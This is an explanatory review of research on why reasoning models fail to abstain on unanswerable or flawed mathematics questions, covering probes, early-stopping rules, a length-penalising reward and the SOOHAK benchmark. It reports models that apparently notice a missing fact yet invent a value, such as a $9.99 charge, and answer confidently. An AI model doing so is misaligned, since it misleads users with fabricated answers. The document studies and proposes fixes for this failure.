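A model that doesn't abstain may have missed the flaw in the question, or it may have noticed it and answered anyway. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* that the second explanation is common. They tested five open reasoning models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on problems from SUM. The prompt forbade extra assumptions and told the models to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked information.

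They found two kinds of failure. In one, the model invented the missing detail, such as a $9.99 handling charge, and calculated an answer. In the other, which they call cognitive fixation, the model was still working when it reached the 10,000-token limit. One model tried to guess the meaning of an undefined operation, ⊗, suggested that the problem might lack information, and then went back to guessing. On the 284 unanswerable problems in SUM's test set, DeepSeek's 8-billion-parameter distilled Llama abstained correctly on 17%, invented an answer on 28% and never finished on 55%.

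To see whether the models had noticed the flaws, Liu and colleagues interrupted the reasoning at many points and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the unfinished cases, the model replied "I don't know" at least once. The models could also often explain the flaw when asked why the question was unanswerable, but finding a flaw is easier after being told there is one than it is unprompted.

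They also trained linear probes on activations from the models' reasoning, using 2,000 pairs of answerable and unanswerable problems. The score at each point was the average of the probe's predictions for all the tokens so far. Accuracy rose as the reasoning progressed and mostly exceeded 80% by the end. Part of this increase may occur because the model has already written that information is missing and the probe is responding to those words.

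The repair that Liu and colleagues propose has two stages and leaves the model's weights unchanged:

1. At the end of each segment of the working, a probe estimates the probability that the question is unanswerable.
2. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the program inserts a warning that information may be missing, tells the model to reply "I don't know" rather than guess, and lets it end its working early.

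The table compares each model before and after the repair.

| Model | SUM: abstained | UMWP: abstained | SUM: accuracy on answerable problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 Distill Llama 8B | 17% → 61% | 31% → 55% | 62% → 61% |
| R1 Distill Qwen 7B | 21% → 74% | 48% → 77% | 70% → 67% |
| R1 Distill Qwen 14B | 37% → 74% | 50% → 60% | 70% → 68% |
| Qwen3 8B | 47% → 75% | 80% → 87% | 61% → 62% |
| Qwen3 14B | 54% → 78% | 82% → 93% | 67% → 65% |

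Every model abstained more often, and accuracy changed little, but some abstentions lacked a valid reason. On SUM, the repaired models identified the flaw in 53–69% of the unanswerable problems.

When the researchers ended the working early without the warning, Qwen3 8B invented answers to 30% of the unanswerable SUM problems, up from 17% with no repair. Correct abstentions also rose, from 47% to 59%, because fewer problems were left unfinished. Cutting off the working can therefore increase both abstentions and invented answers, so it is hard to say how the forced endings in AbstentionBench affected its results.

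### Stopping when doubts accumulate

In *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) count expressions of doubt in a model's written reasoning instead of using a probe. They built a list of 102 telling phrases, such as "impossible to determine", by comparing four models' reasoning on 400 ordinary GSM8K problems with their reasoning on copies that had information removed.

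Their first stopping rule checks whether these phrases appear unusually often. From working on sound problems, it estimates the average gap μ between phrases and the standard deviation σ of the gaps. If N phrases have appeared after t tokens, the rule computes

Z = (N − t/μ) / √(tσ²/μ³).

Suppose μ and σ are both 500 tokens. After 2,000 tokens on a sound problem, the model should have produced about four phrases. If it has produced ten, Z is (10 − 4)/2 = 3. The rule tests Z repeatedly, so the cutoff has to be stricter than for a single test. With 20 tests and a false alarm rate of 5%, the cutoff is about 2.8, so the program would stop the model here. This calculation treats the gaps between phrases as independent, which the researchers acknowledge is an approximation for text.

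The second rule makes fewer assumptions. For each sound problem in a calibration set, it records the highest density of doubt phrases at any checkpoint. With 99 calibration problems and a false alarm rate of 5%, the threshold is the 95th lowest of these values. If a new sound problem comes from the same source, the chance that its density ever exceeds the threshold is at most 5%. Like conformal abstention, the rule loses its guarantee when users ask different kinds of question from those in the calibration set. It also doesn't limit how many flawed problems go undetected.

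Calibration needs no unanswerable questions, which helps because developers can't foresee every way a question might be flawed. Xie, Wang and colleagues tested 12 reasoning models, using different sources for calibration and testing. They report that early stopping saved computation on flawed questions and worked best in mathematics. Developers still have to decide what the model should do after stopping, such as abstaining or asking the user for the missing fact. The method also requires access to the model's working, which not every provider shows in full.

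### Rewarding efficient reasoning

Training can also discourage unnecessary reasoning. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) first compared reasoning and ordinary versions of models from six families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Half of the test came from AbstentionBench and half from QuestBench, which pairs each solvable school mathematics problem with a copy that lacks one necessary value. Matched pairs make a fairer test than deleting all the background, because the two versions share most of their wording and the missing value is harder to spot.

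The reasoning models did worse on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones. The ordinary versions did better on unanswerable questions, mainly because of four of the six pairs. Tsvilodub and colleagues attribute the difference to reasoning training. However, they report the gap between the two kinds of question, which would also widen if reasoning training improved answers to answerable questions and left abstention unchanged.

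The reasoning models also tended to write more on unanswerable questions, even though they had usually identified the missing information within the first quarter of their working. The researchers also analysed responses from 83 people who judged whether similar questions were answerable. These people spent about as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones, and recognised the unanswerable ones at a rate well above chance. Their task was easier than the models' because they saw examples first and chose between "Answerable" and "Not definitively answerable".

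The proposed reward, SURE, combines correctness with a penalty for reasoning that continues after the model has established whether information is missing. Tsvilodub and colleagues trained three models with about 4 billion parameters and one with 8 billion. On average, abstention performance rose by 14.7% and the models' reasoning became 44% shorter, while they kept their ability to answer. About 60% of the training questions were unanswerable, and they came from the same two benchmarks as the test questions, so some of the improvement may come from practising on unanswerable questions rather than from the penalty.

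### Explanations other than reasoning

Several groups have found the same pattern with different prompts, judges and models, so the loss of abstention in small and medium-sized open reasoning models is probably real. It's less clear that reasoning itself causes it.

A lack of unanswerable training examples explains much of the evidence. In experiments by Song and colleagues, models still reasoned but refused most flawed problems once 10% of their training problems were unanswerable. Training without reasoning can do similar damage, as Wei and colleagues found when they fine-tuned Llama on reference answers.

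The lack of unanswerable problems in training explains less neatly why the same s1.1 model abstained less on UMWP when it reasoned for longer. Training may determine how a model uses the extra reasoning. A model not trained to decline might use it to find a plausible value for the missing fact, while one trained on some unanswerable problems might use it to confirm that the fact is missing. Comparing the two models at several reasoning budgets would test this.

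Commercial models vary too much to support a general rule. On SimpleQA, o1 declined more questions than GPT-4o, while o4-mini, a later reasoning model, declined almost none. SimpleQA tests missing knowledge rather than flawed questions, but these differences suggest that how a developer trains a model matters more than whether it reasons.

### Flawed problems written by mathematicians

*SOOHAK* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a mathematics benchmark published in May, tests newer commercial models on 340 problems at graduate or research level and 99 flawed ones. The flawed problems are submissions that reviewers rejected because they contained a contradiction, lacked an assumption or had no unique answer. Their flaws are mistakes rather than deliberate deletions, so they may be harder to recognise than the flaws in other tests' altered problems. On these problems, a model gets credit only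 for diagnosing the flaw.

Son and colleagues gave each problem to 11 models three times, with reasoning switched on.

| Model | Research problems solved, average | Flaws diagnosed, average | Flaws diagnosed at least once in three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 10% | 49% | 74% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 11% | 44% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 16% | 43% | 51% |
| GPT-5 | 26% | 43% | 62% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 30% | 41% | 51% |
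| GPT-5 Mini | 19% | 41% | 56% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 18% | 35% | 47% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 14% | 30% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6% | 28% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10% | 27% | 33% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8% | 3% | 5% |

On average, every model diagnosed fewer than half of the flaws. Solving hard problems and recognising flawed ones seem to be largely separate abilities, since GLM-5 came first at one and near the bottom at the other. With only 99 flawed problems, differences of a few points between models mean little. The last column shows that many failures were inconsistent. GLM-5 found the flaw at least once in 74% of the problems, so it often noticed a flaw in one attempt and missed it in another.

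More computation helped more on the research problems than on the flawed ones. In the Qwen3 family, the share of research problems solved at least once in three attempts rose from 3% with 0.6 billion parameters to 15% with 32 billion. For GPT-OSS-120B, it rose from 19% to 30% with more reasoning effort and a larger token limit. Son and colleagues found no comparable improvement on the flawed problems and leave the reason to future work.

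SOOHAK can't show whether the models would have done better without reasoning, because all of them used it. Qwen3's very low score contrasts with the study by Liu and colleagues, where smaller Qwen3 models abstained more often than the distilled DeepSeek models. That study used easier problems, and its prompt explicitly offered "I don't know" as a reply, so a model's abstention rate in one test may be a poor guide to its rate in another.

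GPT-5 was among the better models at diagnosing flawed problems, yet it had a high hallucination rate on the factual benchmark AA-Omniscience in 2025. The much lower rates of some late-2026 models therefore don't show that those models would notice a contradiction in a mathematics problem.
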